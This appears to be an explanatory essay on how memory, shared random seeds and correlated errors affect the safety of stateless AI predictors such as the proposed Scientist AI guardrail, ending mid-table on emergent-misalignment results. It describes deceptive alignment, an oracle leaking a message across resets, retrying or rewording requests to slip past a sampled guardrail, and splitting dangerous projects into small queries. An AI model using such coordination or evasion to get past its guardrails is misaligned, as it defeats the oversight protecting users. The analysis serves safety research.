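# Memory and shared randomness across queries in predictors trained on separate questions

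## What training on separate questions fixes and what it leaves open

A predictor is a trained system that returns, for each question, either a probability or an answer drawn at random from a probability distribution. For example, a weather model might output a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, then draws one word according to those probabilities.

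Developers usually train a predictor on unrelated questions, one at a time. After each answer, a formula computes a penalty (the loss) from the answer and the actual outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to lower that penalty. In deployment, however, questions can be linked. The server may keep notes on earlier questions, several calls may use the same random numbers, and an answer may change what people do and therefore what they ask next. Training on separate questions does not constrain how the system uses these links.

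Some AI safety researchers want to rely on predictors because a predictor only answers questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design, the Scientist AI, which would estimate the probability of statements about the world. It would also serve as a guardrail by estimating the harm an output may cause, so that ordinary program code can withhold the output if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Each query is a pair (x, y), which asks how probable y is given the context x. A dangerous project could reach a guardrail as hundreds of small queries, so safety depends on how the answers relate to each other as well as on the answers themselves.

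### Why only the true probability is optimal

Take one yes/no question whose true probability of "yes" is p, and let the predictor report q. Log loss charges −log q if the outcome is "yes" and −log(1 − q) if it is "no". A confident wrong report is very expensive: as q approaches 0 and the outcome turns out to be "yes", the penalty grows without limit. On average the predictor pays

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

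The slope of this curve is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). For any q strictly between 0 and 1 the denominator is positive, so the curve falls while q is below p, rises once q is above p, and has its only lowest point at q = p. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a similar proof and handles the end points separately. The only best report is 1 if "yes" is certain and 0 if it is impossible.

With p = 0.7 and natural logarithms, the average penalty is 0.611 for reporting 0.7, 0.693 for reporting 0.5 and 0.765 for reporting 0.9. Not every plausible penalty is lowest for the honest report. If the developer instead used the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the average penalty would be 0.42 for an honest 0.7 but only 0.30 for a report of 1, so training would push the predictor to exaggerate.

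A loss is strictly proper when its expected value is lowest only at the true distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest and proposed the squared distance between forecast and outcome. They also state that the average of a strictly proper loss over the inputs that come up in training is lowest exactly when the predicted distribution matches the true one for almost every such input.

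A predictor is at the exact optimum when it attains the lowest possible loss on every query the loss covers. No real system reaches this point, but it is a useful reference because the loss there fully determines each answer taken alone. In the Scientist AI design, the target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed dataset by Bayes' rule. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a training objective that is zero at the posterior and positive for every other predictor.

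### The worry about an internal agent

Training selects a system for its answers, whatever process produces them. That process could be an internal agent with its own aims, which answers correctly because correct answers serve those aims. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives the best-known version of this idea, which it calls deceptive alignment, and illustrates it with a robot on a three-by-three grid.

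The robot starts in the bottom left corner and runs five times. The trainer wants it to reach the top left corner, A, but the robot aims to reach the top right corner, B, in as many runs as possible. The trainer can modify the robot only after each of the first two runs. If the robot heads for B in one of these training runs, the trainer changes its aim and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both, it can reach B in the remaining three runs. A robot that knows these rules can therefore reach B more often by going to A during training.

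For this to happen, according to the paper, the agent needs a goal that extends across parameter updates, some model of the objective that training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will eventually end. The paper presented all this as hypothetical. *Scheming AIs* (2023), which quotes the definition, takes "alignment" in the name to mean agreement with the training objective, which need not match human interests. Bengio and colleagues support the general worry by citing growing evidence of deceptive and self-preserving behaviour in existing AI systems. They attribute the problem to training systems to imitate human text and rewarding them for pleasing evaluators, both of which their own design avoids. This evidence is therefore less relevant to a predictor that learns only to match a posterior.

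For a predictor, going to corner A corresponds to reporting the right probability. Suppose the internal agent is inside an exactly optimal predictor. It cannot shift any single answer away from the right probability, since that would have raised the loss. But it might still care how its answers combine. For example, it might act only after a certain earlier question has been asked, or arrange for several random answers to come out "yes" together.

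A dangerous agent may need such links between queries. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the Scientist AI, argues that pursuing a goal requires a persistent state to keep track of it. Bengio and colleagues limit their safety argument to harms that require many wrong safety judgments, or very large errors in them, and they expect that the wrong judgments would have to be consistent with one another across many queries or users. The argument from persistent state is weakened by the fact that the trained parameters are the same in every call, so a goal encoded in them persists without memory. Removing writable memory removes the agent's knowledge of what has happened since deployment, but it leaves such a goal in place.

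### What the training loss depends on

Call anything that survives one query and can affect the answer to a later one the state: a notes file, a cache, a counter, a stored random number. Then write the deployed system as

K(answer, new state | query, old state),

the probability that the system, given this query and this old state, returns this answer and leaves this new state behind. In training on separate questions the developer resets the state to the same value, s₀, before every question. Let c(query, answer) be the average penalty for an answer to a query. The expected loss is then a sum over all queries, answers and new states:

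Loss = Σ P(query) × K(answer, new state | query, s₀) × c(query, answer).

The penalty does not involve the new state, because the next reset wipes the state before anything reads it. The sum over new states therefore applies to K alone and yields the plain answer distribution at the reset state:

A(answer | query, s₀) = Σ K(answer, new state | query, s₀), summed over new states.

What remains is

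Loss = Σ P(query) × A(answer | query, s₀) × c(query, answer).

The argument changes slightly for language models, because their developers score the probability the model assigns to the correct answer instead of scoring a sampled answer. The penalty is then −log A(correct answer | query, s₀), which again involves only A at s₀. Two systems with the same A at the reset state have the same training loss, however much they differ otherwise. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, also neither encourages nor discourages a change that leaves A at s₀ the same.

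Training on separate questions leaves three things undetermined. The first is what the system writes to its state. K at the reset state s₀ factors into A(answer | query, s₀) times a writing rule, W(new state | query, answer, s₀), and W drops out of the loss. The second is how the system behaves in any state other than s₀, since the loss contains no term for it. The third is how random draws in one call relate to random draws in another, since K gives only the probabilities for a single call. Each answer can be written as a function of the query, the state and a random number u between 0 and 1. Training determines how often each answer comes up as u varies, but not whether two calls use the same u.

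For example, suppose the state is a single bit that starts every training question at 0. In state 0 the system reports 0.7 for the question above, which is correct. Whenever a query mentions a certain company, the system sets the bit to 1, and in state 1 it reports 0.01 for the same question. Its average training loss on that question is 0.611, the same as without the bit. A developer could find and correct the problem by scoring the system in state 1, where its loss is 3.227, but not if they reset the state before every question.

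None of this means that training will produce such a system. The same parameters govern a network's behaviour in the states it was trained on and in all others, so its good behaviour may well carry over. The derivation shows only that the loss is the same whether or not it does. Developers can narrow the gap between training and deployment in two ways. They can make the deployed system stateless, as Bengio and colleagues define their predictor to be, so that its answers depend only on the current query. Or they can score linked questions together, which changes the loss.

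### How far two answers can move together

The freedom to link random draws has exact limits. Let two answers be "yes" with probabilities a and b. These are the marginal distributions, the distribution of each answer taken alone. The joint distribution also gives the probability that both are "yes". That probability cannot exceed the smaller of a and b, because "both" is one of the ways in which either answer can be "yes". It also has a floor. The chance that at least one answer is "yes" equals a + b minus the chance of both, and it cannot be more than 1. So

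max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both "yes") ≤ min(a, b),

and every value in this range is attainable. With a = b = 0.5 the probability that both answers are "yes" can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5, against 0.25 for independent answers.

A coupling links random answers without changing each answer's own distribution. One shared random number u is enough to produce either extreme. Two calls always agree if both answer "yes" when u is below 0.5. They always disagree if one answers "yes" when u is below 0.5 and the other answers "yes" when it is not.

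| How the two calls draw | Both "yes" | Only the first | Only the second | Both "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random numbers | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Same number, same rule | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Same number, opposite rules | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In every row each answer is "yes" half the time, so a loss that scores one answer at a time gives all three systems the same value.

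The gap widens when the events are rare. If ten safety checks each draw a verdict at random and wrongly clear a dangerous request with probability 0.01, the probability that all ten fail together is 10⁻²⁰ when they are independent, but 0.01 when they share one random number and one rule. In both cases the average number of wrong clearances is 0.1, and an auditor who counts each check's errors over many trials finds the same 1% rate. Coupling makes the errors occur together, so it greatly raises the probability of a harm that requires ten wrong clearances at once.

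Forecasting researchers have found the same problem for reasons unrelated to hidden agents. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) compares two models of a coin. In one, each toss independently lands heads with probability 2/3. In the other, the coin always lands heads or always lands tails, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on any single toss, but the first gives five tails in a row a probability of 1/243 and the second gives it 1/3. Scoring single tosses therefore cannot distinguish the models, even if only one is right. The problem also appears in trained networks. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) found clear differences among learning methods when it scored them on ten predictions at once.

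Coupling can also be useful. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) describes networks that take a random index as an extra input. Averaging over the index gives the prediction for one question, while keeping the index fixed across several questions makes the predictions depend on one another. This dependence is intentional, because it lets the network represent uncertainty about facts that affect all the questions, such as whether the coin is rigged.

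### A reported probability, a sampled answer and a joint probability

Discussions of linked answers often confuse three quantities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of rain on a given day is 0.5 in Montreal and 0.5 in neighbouring Laval, and that the probability of rain in both is 0.45.

When asked to report a probability for the Montreal question, a predictor at the exact optimum returns 0.5 every time. The report involves no randomness, so there is nothing to couple. The bounds give the same result, because if two reports each have probability 1, they occur together with probability 1. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail works with reported probabilities, so the ten random checks above do not describe it, and any errors it makes are the same on every call.

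A sampled answer is a "yes" or a "no" that the system draws with those odds. Training on separate questions does not determine how the draws for different questions are related. If two calls about Montreal and Laval share a random number, their answers will always agree, but the agreement carries no information about the weather.

The joint probability of two events is a statement about the world, and a user can ask for it in a single query, such as how probable rain is in both Montreal and Laval. The right answer is 0.45, and a strictly proper loss that covers the query determines that answer as it would any other. Bengio and colleagues build their queries from statements joined by "and" and "not", so their language includes such questions, up to a limit on length. Coupling does not affect the answer. If the predictor reported 0.6, at least one of its three reports (for Montreal, Laval and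 both) would have to be wrong, since the bounds limit the joint probability to at most 0.5.

Independent answers are therefore not always more faithful to the world. Two separate calls with independent draws would both return "yes" a quarter of the time, although it rains in both places 45% of the time. A user who wants sampled answers that match the world can draw the Montreal answer, add it to the context and then ask about Laval. If it rains in Montreal, the right probability for Laval is 0.9, so both answers will be "yes" with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The second answer then depends on the first through the text of the query, which anyone can read.

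### Where the optimum is unique

The exact optimum is unique only on the queries that the loss covers. The theorem that Waghmare and Ziegel state holds for "almost every" input because an input that comes up in training with probability zero adds nothing to the average loss, so the predictor can return anything there without increasing the loss. Bengio and colleagues require more, a match on every query in a fixed family of bounded length, but this still leaves queries outside the family unconstrained.

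The same reasoning applies to the state. The system's full input is the pair of query and state, and training on separate questions covers only the pairs that contain s₀. A familiar query in an unfamiliar state is in effect a new question.

Some queries have no right answer. The probability of y given x is the probability of x and y together divided by the probability of x. If x contradicts the data, both probabilities are zero and the ratio is undefined, so every answer satisfies the training objective equally well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats this as a safety problem, because a hidden process could pick whichever answer suits it, and proposes excluding inconsistent questions.

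Rare queries have a milder version of the same problem. Reporting 0.01 where the truth is 0.7 adds 2.6 to the loss on that question. If the question makes up one millionth of training, the average loss rises by 0.0000026, which a developer would hardly notice. The error would disappear at the exact optimum, but a real system stops short of that, and its average loss can be tiny even if its error on a rare query is large.

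### Two questions to put to every case

Any arrangement that links queries raises the same two questions. The first is whether a process inside the predictor can learn anything about earlier queries during a later call. It can if something other than the current query reaches the later call and varies with what came before. The second is whether the predictor can coordinate its answers across queries, so that together they produce an outcome that the same answers would rarely or never produce if given independently.

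The answer to both is no if the state returns to s₀ before every call, each call draws fresh and independent random numbers, and the predictor is exactly optimal on every query users ask. For any fixed list of queries, the joint distribution of the answers is then the product of the correct marginals, so an internal agent has nothing left to choose.

When one of the conditions fails, whether calls learn about each other and whether they coordinate can have different answers. Calls that share a random number can coordinate even though neither learns what the other was about. A predictor that reads a log of past queries learns a great deal about them, but it does not coordinate its answers if it still reports the exact posterior whatever the log contains. A predictor with no memory or randomness that makes errors learns nothing about earlier queries, but its errors may fit together simply because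 they all come from the same parameters.

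## A proposed predictor with no memory between queries

The idea of clearing an AI's memory after every answer predates the Scientist AI and comes from research on oracles, AI systems that act on the world only by answering questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined several ways of controlling an oracle in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow kind of AI. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a stricter version that would answer only yes/no questions and be reset after every answer. Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, studied what such an oracle could still do if its goals conflicted with human values.

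A reset erases whatever the oracle has learned since its last start, but every restarted copy runs the same program. If the operators number their questions, a copy that reads "question 5" can answer with the fifth bit of a fixed message without knowing what the first four copies answered. The reset cannot prevent this, because an oracle with its own goals is free to answer "yes" or "no" to any question. The Scientist AI combines the reset with a training target that leaves only one right answer to each question.

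### How the Scientist AI works

Bengio and colleagues divide the system into three stages. In the first, called contextualization, a program rewrites raw sources as statements that are either true or false. "Hello!" is neither, so the program records that a certain person said "Hello!". Most sentences in the data become records of this kind, with the source and date attached. The program reserves plain factual wording for direct measurements, computed results and proven statements. A Flat Earth Society claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward therefore enters the data as something the society stated in 2025, and the predictor should separately give the claim itself a very low probability. This stage is meant to let the predictor learn from human text without learning to imitate the goals that people express in it. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for the stage but not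 a finished algorithm.

In the second stage, developers train the predictor on these records. The prior covers causal models, which are programs that describe how each fact depends on others, and favours short ones. Conditioning on the dataset gives the Bayesian posterior, which puts more weight on programs that explain the dataset well. The predictor can estimate a posterior probability directly, or it can use a second model, the Explainer, to propose other statements that bear on the query. For example, if someone has claimed that a drug works, the Explainer must propose the statement that the drug does work. The predictor then samples whether each proposed statement is true and averages its answers over several samples.

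The third stage is the scaffold, ordinary program code that controls which answers are released. It queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is not. It withholds the answer if release would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p / (1 − p)), by at least a set threshold. If the probability of harm is 0.001 without the answer and 0.002 with it, the log-odds rise by 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer.

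The complete system can still act in the world, because the scaffold may also use the predictor to check actions that another AI proposes. Bengio and colleagues want any goals to be in code that people can audit, not in the predictor.

### The rule against memory

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper on the Scientist AI, states that an agent needs a persistent state. The design would therefore use a "fresh instance" for each query. If the network has a recurrent mechanism, which carries information from one part of a long text to the next, that mechanism would restart from its initial values at each query, so that two identical calls give identical results. According to the paper, a developer could undo this safeguard by feeding the system's answers and new observations back into the next query, which would let it update its knowledge across calls and turn it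 into an agent.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define a predictor as a function that assigns one number between 0 and 1 to each query in a fixed family. According to a footnote, the definition also requires that the output depend only on the current query and "not on any internal record of queries previously evaluated during deployment", and that the predictor keep no writable memory from one query to the next. This requirement covers only internal records, so a user or the scaffold may still write earlier questions into the context x, which makes them part of the current query.

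### What follows from having no memory

A predictor with no memory between queries computes each answer as f(query, u), where the trained parameters determine f and u is the random number for that call. A sampled "yes" or "no" depends on u, but a directly reported probability does not.

The order of the queries does not matter, because f(query, u) does not depend on the query's position in a list or on the other queries in it. If a user asks the same ten questions in a different order, each reported probability stays the same and each sampled answer has the same distribution.

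Now suppose the user chooses the second query after seeing the first answer. Let h stand for everything that happened before the second call, and let each call draw its random number independently of everything before it. Then

P(answer₂ | query₂, h) = P(f(query₂, u₂) = answer₂) = A(answer₂ | query₂),

where A is the answer distribution from the previous section, now without a state. The history h has dropped out. If two different histories lead the user to send the same text, the answer has the same distribution after both.

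The text of a query can still carry information about the past. For example, "As you told me on Monday, the dam is weak" reveals that there was a conversation on Monday. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that a hidden agent could try to work out its situation in this way. Its first remedy is to leave any mention of the AI out of the query. Where that is impossible, the questioner can specify in x a hypothetical world in which the AI is disconnected from its surroundings. If the hypothetical contradicts the training data, however, it has no right answer. The researchers suggest using a second instance of the system to check whether releasing the answer would cause harm.

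The third result concerns several answers together. Let U be the user's rule for choosing questions. The probability of a whole exchange of two questions is

U(query₁) × A(answer₁ | query₁) × U(query₂ | query₁, answer₁) × A(answer₂ | query₂),

and each further question adds one factor of each kind. If the user fixes the list of questions in advance, every U equals 1, and the joint distribution of the answers is the product of their separate distributions.

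At the exact optimum, each A matches the posterior, which depends only on the prior and the dataset, and each U depends only on the user. So if two exactly optimal predictors have no memory and only one contains an internal agent, every possible exchange has the same probability with both, whatever rule the user follows. If the answers are the predictor's only effect on the world, the agent therefore has no influence on what happens.

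For example, suppose the posterior probability that a river floods this week is 0.6. If the predictor samples "yes", the user asks whether the water will reach the old town given that the river floods, which has probability 0.3. If it samples "no", the user asks whether the river will flood next week given that it does not flood this week, which has probability 0.2. Each call answers "yes" when its random number is below the relevant probability. The table shows how often each exchange occurs when the two calls use independent random numbers and when they use the same one.

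| Answers | Independent random numbers | Same random number |
|---|---|---|
| Flood this week, reaches the old town | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Flood this week, does not reach it | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| No flood this week, flood next week | 0.08 | 0 |
| No flood in either week | 0.32 | 0.40 |

If each call draws its own random number, an exactly optimal predictor can produce only the independent column, which also agrees with the posterior for the river. In the other column, a user who is told that the river will flood is also told half the time that the water will reach the old town, although the correct figure is 30%.

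### Conditions on the queries and the training

The results on order and history hold for any predictor without memory, even if its answers are bad. The claim that an internal agent has no influence also requires the predictor to match the posterior on every query users ask, so the training objective must cover all of those queries.

The family of queries that Bengio and colleagues use is countable, so developers can in principle give every query a positive share of training. For example, they could give half of the training to the first query, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on. Any wrong answer would then raise the average loss, so the optimum would be unique on every query in the family. However, the twentieth query would receive only about a millionth of the training. Bengio and colleagues also require a minimum share for the queries that the guardrail relies on,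 but the minimum applies to the group as a whole, so any single query in it may still receive very little.

Even within the family, a real predictor can only approach the optimum. For a proven theorem the posterior is exactly 1, while a trainable predictor returns numbers strictly between 0 and 1. The predictor also stores each answer with a fixed number of bits, and with 16 bits, rounding can shift an answer by up to about 0.000015. Limited computing power causes a much larger error, since calculating the posterior exactly is generally infeasible. Bengio and colleagues assume that, as training continues, the predictor comes close to the posterior on a share of deployment queries that approaches 100%, but at any point in a real training run, some answers will still be wrong.

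### When the answer depends on sampled explanations

Independent random numbers matter even for a predictor that reports probabilities if it uses the Explainer. When the predictor averages over a small set of sampled explanations, the probability it reports depends on which samples it drew. Bengio and colleagues use the same notation, Q(y | x), for the direct answer and for the average, and do not specify whether the samples are independent across calls.

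Suppose a guardrail blocks any request whose estimated probability of harm is at least 1%, and one request can cause harm only if a hidden fact is true. The fact has probability 0.1 and, if it is true, the request causes harm with probability 0.2. The correct estimate is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the guardrail should block the request. Now suppose the predictor samples ten times whether the fact is true and averages the resulting probabilities of harm. With probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, all ten samples are false, so the estimate is zero and the guardrail allows the request. If at least one sample is true, the estimate is at least 0.02 and the guardrail blocks the request.

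How often this happens across several calls depends on the seed, the starting value a computer uses to generate random numbers. The table compares five different requests of this kind with one request sent five times.

| Seed | One request passes | All five different requests pass | A request sent five times passes at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| New and independent for every call | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.88 |
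| Computed from the text of the query | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.35 |
| The same for all calls | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Independent seeds make it unlikely that all five different requests pass, but they let a user retry a request until the samples are favourable. They also break the 2025 rule that identical calls give identical results. The predictor can follow that rule without any memory by computing the seed from the query's text, using a function that gives different queries unrelated seeds. A user can still reword the request to get a new seed. If all calls share one seed, the five requests pass or fail together. Taking 100 samples instead of ten lowers the chance that one request passes to about 0.024. The chance that all five pass is then also about 0.024 with a shared seed, compared with about seven in a billion with independent seeds.

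A predictor whose common seed never changes still meets the 2026 definition of stateless, because its output depends only on the current query and it writes nothing to memory. Developers would therefore have to state and check independence between calls separately from the absence of memory.

### The role of statelessness in the safety argument

Bengio and colleagues treat statelessness as a secondary reason to trust the predictor. They call it "a further mitigation" against strategies that need a persistent state, in reply to the objection that any capable system with a persistent goal may develop further goals, such as preserving itself. Their main argument relies on consequence-invariant training, in which nothing in the objective, the parameter updates or the choice of the final version depends on what the predictor's answers would cause in the world. They claim that dangerous predictors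 are rare among predictors with the same loss, so training that ignores consequences is unlikely to find one. This argument is meant for predictors that have not reached the optimum, which can give wrong answers even without memory.

The formal version still assumes that the predictor is stateless, because it treats a predictor as a function from queries to numbers. A system whose answers vary with a stored record is not such a function unless the record counts as part of the query. The theorem therefore does not cover a system whose developer adds memory after training.

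The theorem also assumes that training does not greatly increase the share of dangerous predictors among those with the same loss. For readers who doubt this assumption, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler argument. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the guarded system approaches one whose guardrail uses the posterior itself. They have to assume this ideal system is safe, because many releases that are each acceptable could together greatly increase risk. Suppose the guardrail blocks any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by 0.1 or more, and fifty answers each raise them by 0.09. If the effects add up, the answers raise the log-odds by 4.5 in total, which takes the risk from one in a million to about ninety in a million. An exactly optimal predictor that sees one answer at a time would estimate each increase correctly, and the guardrail would release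 all fifty.

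## Errors that fit together across queries without any memory

The guardrail in the previous section made no mistakes when it released fifty individually acceptable answers. Real predictors do make mistakes, and those mistakes can fit together even if the predictor has no memory. Suppose a trained predictor underestimates the danger of any request that appears to come from a nurse. Someone who splits a dangerous project into hundreds of small queries, each written as if by a nurse, will pass every check. The errors agree because the same parameters produce all of them, even though no information passes between calls.

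Once a predictor is trained, its answers to a fixed list of queries are independent if each call draws its own random numbers. But training starts from random parameters and usually processes the data in a random order, so developers do not know in advance which predictor it will produce, and all later queries go to that same predictor. If one training run in a thousand produces a certain flaw, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all the errors that follow from it occur together. The safety argument of Bengio and colleagues therefore concerns the probability that training produces a predictor whose errors add up to serious harm.

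### What makes a predictor dangerous

The designers first choose a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. They then compare two policies. Under one, the scaffold releases the answers of a predictor Q whenever the guardrail, which also runs on Q, allows it. Under the other, it never releases an answer. The residual risk of Q is the difference in the log-odds of H:

a(Q) = logit P(H | guarded Q) − logit P(H | no answers),

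where logit stands for the log-odds and negative differences count as zero. P is the Bayesian posterior, so the definition measures harm by what the data support, which may differ from the truth.

A predictor is dangerous if a(Q) exceeds A_safe, a limit that the designers set for the whole deployment. If A_safe is 1 and the background risk is one in a million, a predictor is dangerous if it raises the risk above about 2.7 in a million. The definition covers wrong answers from any cause, including an ordinary blind spot or an internal agent.

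### Theorem 5.26

Bengio and colleagues sort predictors by training loss into bands of equal width. Two predictors in the same band disagree with the posterior by about the same total amount, but they may disagree on different queries. Within each band, some fraction of predictors is dangerous. Two quantities describe this fraction:

- R_shell is the largest dangerous fraction in any band among randomly initialized predictors, before training.
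- C_bad limits how much training can raise the fraction. At every training step and in every band, the dangerous fraction among the predictors that training produces is at most C_bad times the fraction among untrained ones.

Write P₀ for probabilities at initialization and Pₜ for probabilities across training runs at step t. The theorem states that

Pₜ(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

To prove it, split the probability by loss band B:

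Pₜ(dangerous) = Σ Pₜ(dangerous | B) × Pₜ(B).

By the definition of C_bad, each Pₜ(dangerous | B) is at most C_bad × P₀(dangerous | B), which is at most C_bad × R_shell by the definition of R_shell. The result follows because the probabilities Pₜ(B) add up to 1. The proof also requires that training never reach a set of predictors that had probability zero at initialization.

For example, suppose there are three bands whose dangerous fractions at initialization are 1, 4 and 2 in a million, and C_bad is 10. If training ends in these bands with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most 25 in a million. The theorem gives the looser limit of 40 in a million, because it applies the worst band's fraction to every band.

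The proof is short because it relies mostly on the assumption about C_bad. If R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is a thousand, the bound is one in a thousand, but if C_bad is a million, the bound is 1, which is trivial. Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that points towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. They expect R_shell to be small because a dangerous predictor must make its errors on particular queries and in a particular direction.

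Neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues propose that testers search narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. Random sampling is of little use at low losses, which matter most, because a randomly initialized network almost never has a low loss. Bengio and colleagues suggest using methods from statistical physics that can sample such rare cases.

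### The mental-health chatbot

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the rarity of dangerous predictors with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. H is severe psychological harm to a number of users who were healthy at the start. Causing it would probably take many conversations in which each reply makes the user a little more vulnerable and the guardrail wrongly accepts it. Suppose 100 replies to each of 100 users are critical, so the guardrail has to make 10,000 errors. Suppose also that in any loss band, 1 in 100 predictors makes any particular one of these errors. If the errors are independent, the fraction of predictors that makes all of them is

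0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues call the error rate illustrative and say that their theorem does not assume independence. The calculation does not estimate R_shell, the actual fraction of predictors with the whole pattern of errors.

At the same error rate, the chance that a predictor makes all 10,000 errors can be far larger. As with the ten safety checks that shared a random number, it can equal the chance of making any one of them, here 1 in 100. This happens if the same predictors make every error. For example, 1 predictor in 100 might have learned that gradual flattery is harmless and accept all 10,000 replies, while the other 99 reject them all.

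In intermediate cases, the fraction of predictors that make all the errors depends on how many independent causes the errors have. If the errors fall into k groups, each with its own cause, and each cause is present in 1 predictor in 100, the fraction is 0.01ᵏ.

| Causes of the 10,000 errors | Fraction of predictors that make them all |
|---|---|
| A separate cause for every reply | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| One cause for each user | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
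| Five causes in total | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One cause | 10⁻² |

With a single cause and a C_bad of 10, the theorem allows a 10% chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Even a rare cause can dominate the result. If one predictor in a million has a flaw that produces every error, and all other errors are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all the errors is still about one in a million.

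A flaw this broad should raise the training loss, and Bengio and colleagues rely on this when they argue that broad errors tend to move a predictor into a different band. However, serious harms are usually improbable, and a loss such as log loss increases only slightly when a small probability is understated. If the correct probability is 0.02 and the guardrail's estimate is 0.005, the average loss rises by only 0.013, although the log-odds fall by 1.4. If such queries make up 1% of training, the overall loss rises by about 0.00013. A guardrail that compares log-odds is therefore sensitive to errors that barely change the loss.

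### When dangerous predictors stop being rare

An appendix to the 2026 paper replaces the product of C_bad and R_shell with a more detailed bound. Within a loss band, the chance that a trained predictor is dangerous is at most

exp(K + K_μ + log N − dΨ).

K measures how well features that training can detect, such as gradient size, happen to identify dangerous predictors. K_μ measures how much the initialization favours dangerous predictors, and N is the number of error patterns that could support the harm. d is the number of dimensions, which is roughly the number of possible queries, and Ψ is the rate at which dangerous predictors become rarer with each dimension. The bound is tiny if dΨ is much larger than the other terms.

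Assumption B.3 states that dangerous patterns are at least this rare under a neutral reference distribution over the band. Bengio and colleagues explain in Remark B.4 how the exponent dΨ can collapse. A direction is one way of changing a predictor, and it is flat if the loss barely rises along it. The band therefore contains many predictors that differ along flat directions. If the harmful errors lie along a flat direction, dangerous predictors may be common in the band.

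Their simplest case shows how much depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose a predictor's errors point in a uniformly random direction in a space of d dimensions, m of which matter for the harm. On average, those m dimensions carry a share m/d of the squared error. The chance that they carry at least a larger share v is at most exp(−dD/2), where

D = v log(v / (m/d)) + (1 − v) log((1 − v) / (1 − m/d)).

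With d = 10,000, m = 100 and v = 0.5, the chance is below 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰. If the network's errors instead vary in only ten independent ways, and one of them shifts all 100 harm-related answers together, then d = 10 and m = 1, and the chance is about 1.5%. In half of those cases the shift makes the guardrail too cautious, so the chance of a shift in the dangerous direction is about 0.7%.

### Evidence from fine-tuned language models

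Research on emergent misalignment suggests that many errors in today's language models can share a few causes. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that this kind of fine-tuning led models to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers unrelated to code. Betley's team found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

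Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the experiment to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each kind, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either type of wrong answer, but not on correct answers, produced broad misalignment. The researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a breakdown into 2.1 million features, each a direction in activation space. They identified ten features that most strongly control the misalignment. Strengthening one of these, a "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

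A very small change to a model can be enough to produce the effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports producing it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, in some cases with a single rank-1 adapter, a parameter update that responds to one direction of activity and adds to one other.

Nadaf tested whether the shared cause exists before fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same responses twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious one. The differences in the model's internal activity defined a small set of persona directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning prevented the misalignment, and adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4% of cases. The internal changes in three separately fine-tuned models also pointed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared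 with 0.11 for random changes.

Other interventions had partial effects. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a smaller Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They ranked each copy's attention heads, the components that move information between words, by contribution to misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on risky financial data and then steered it towards honesty. The table shows the share of misaligned answers. The studies used different questions and judges, so only figures from the same study are comparable.

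| Study and intervention | Before or without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Nadaf: persona directions removed during fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% |
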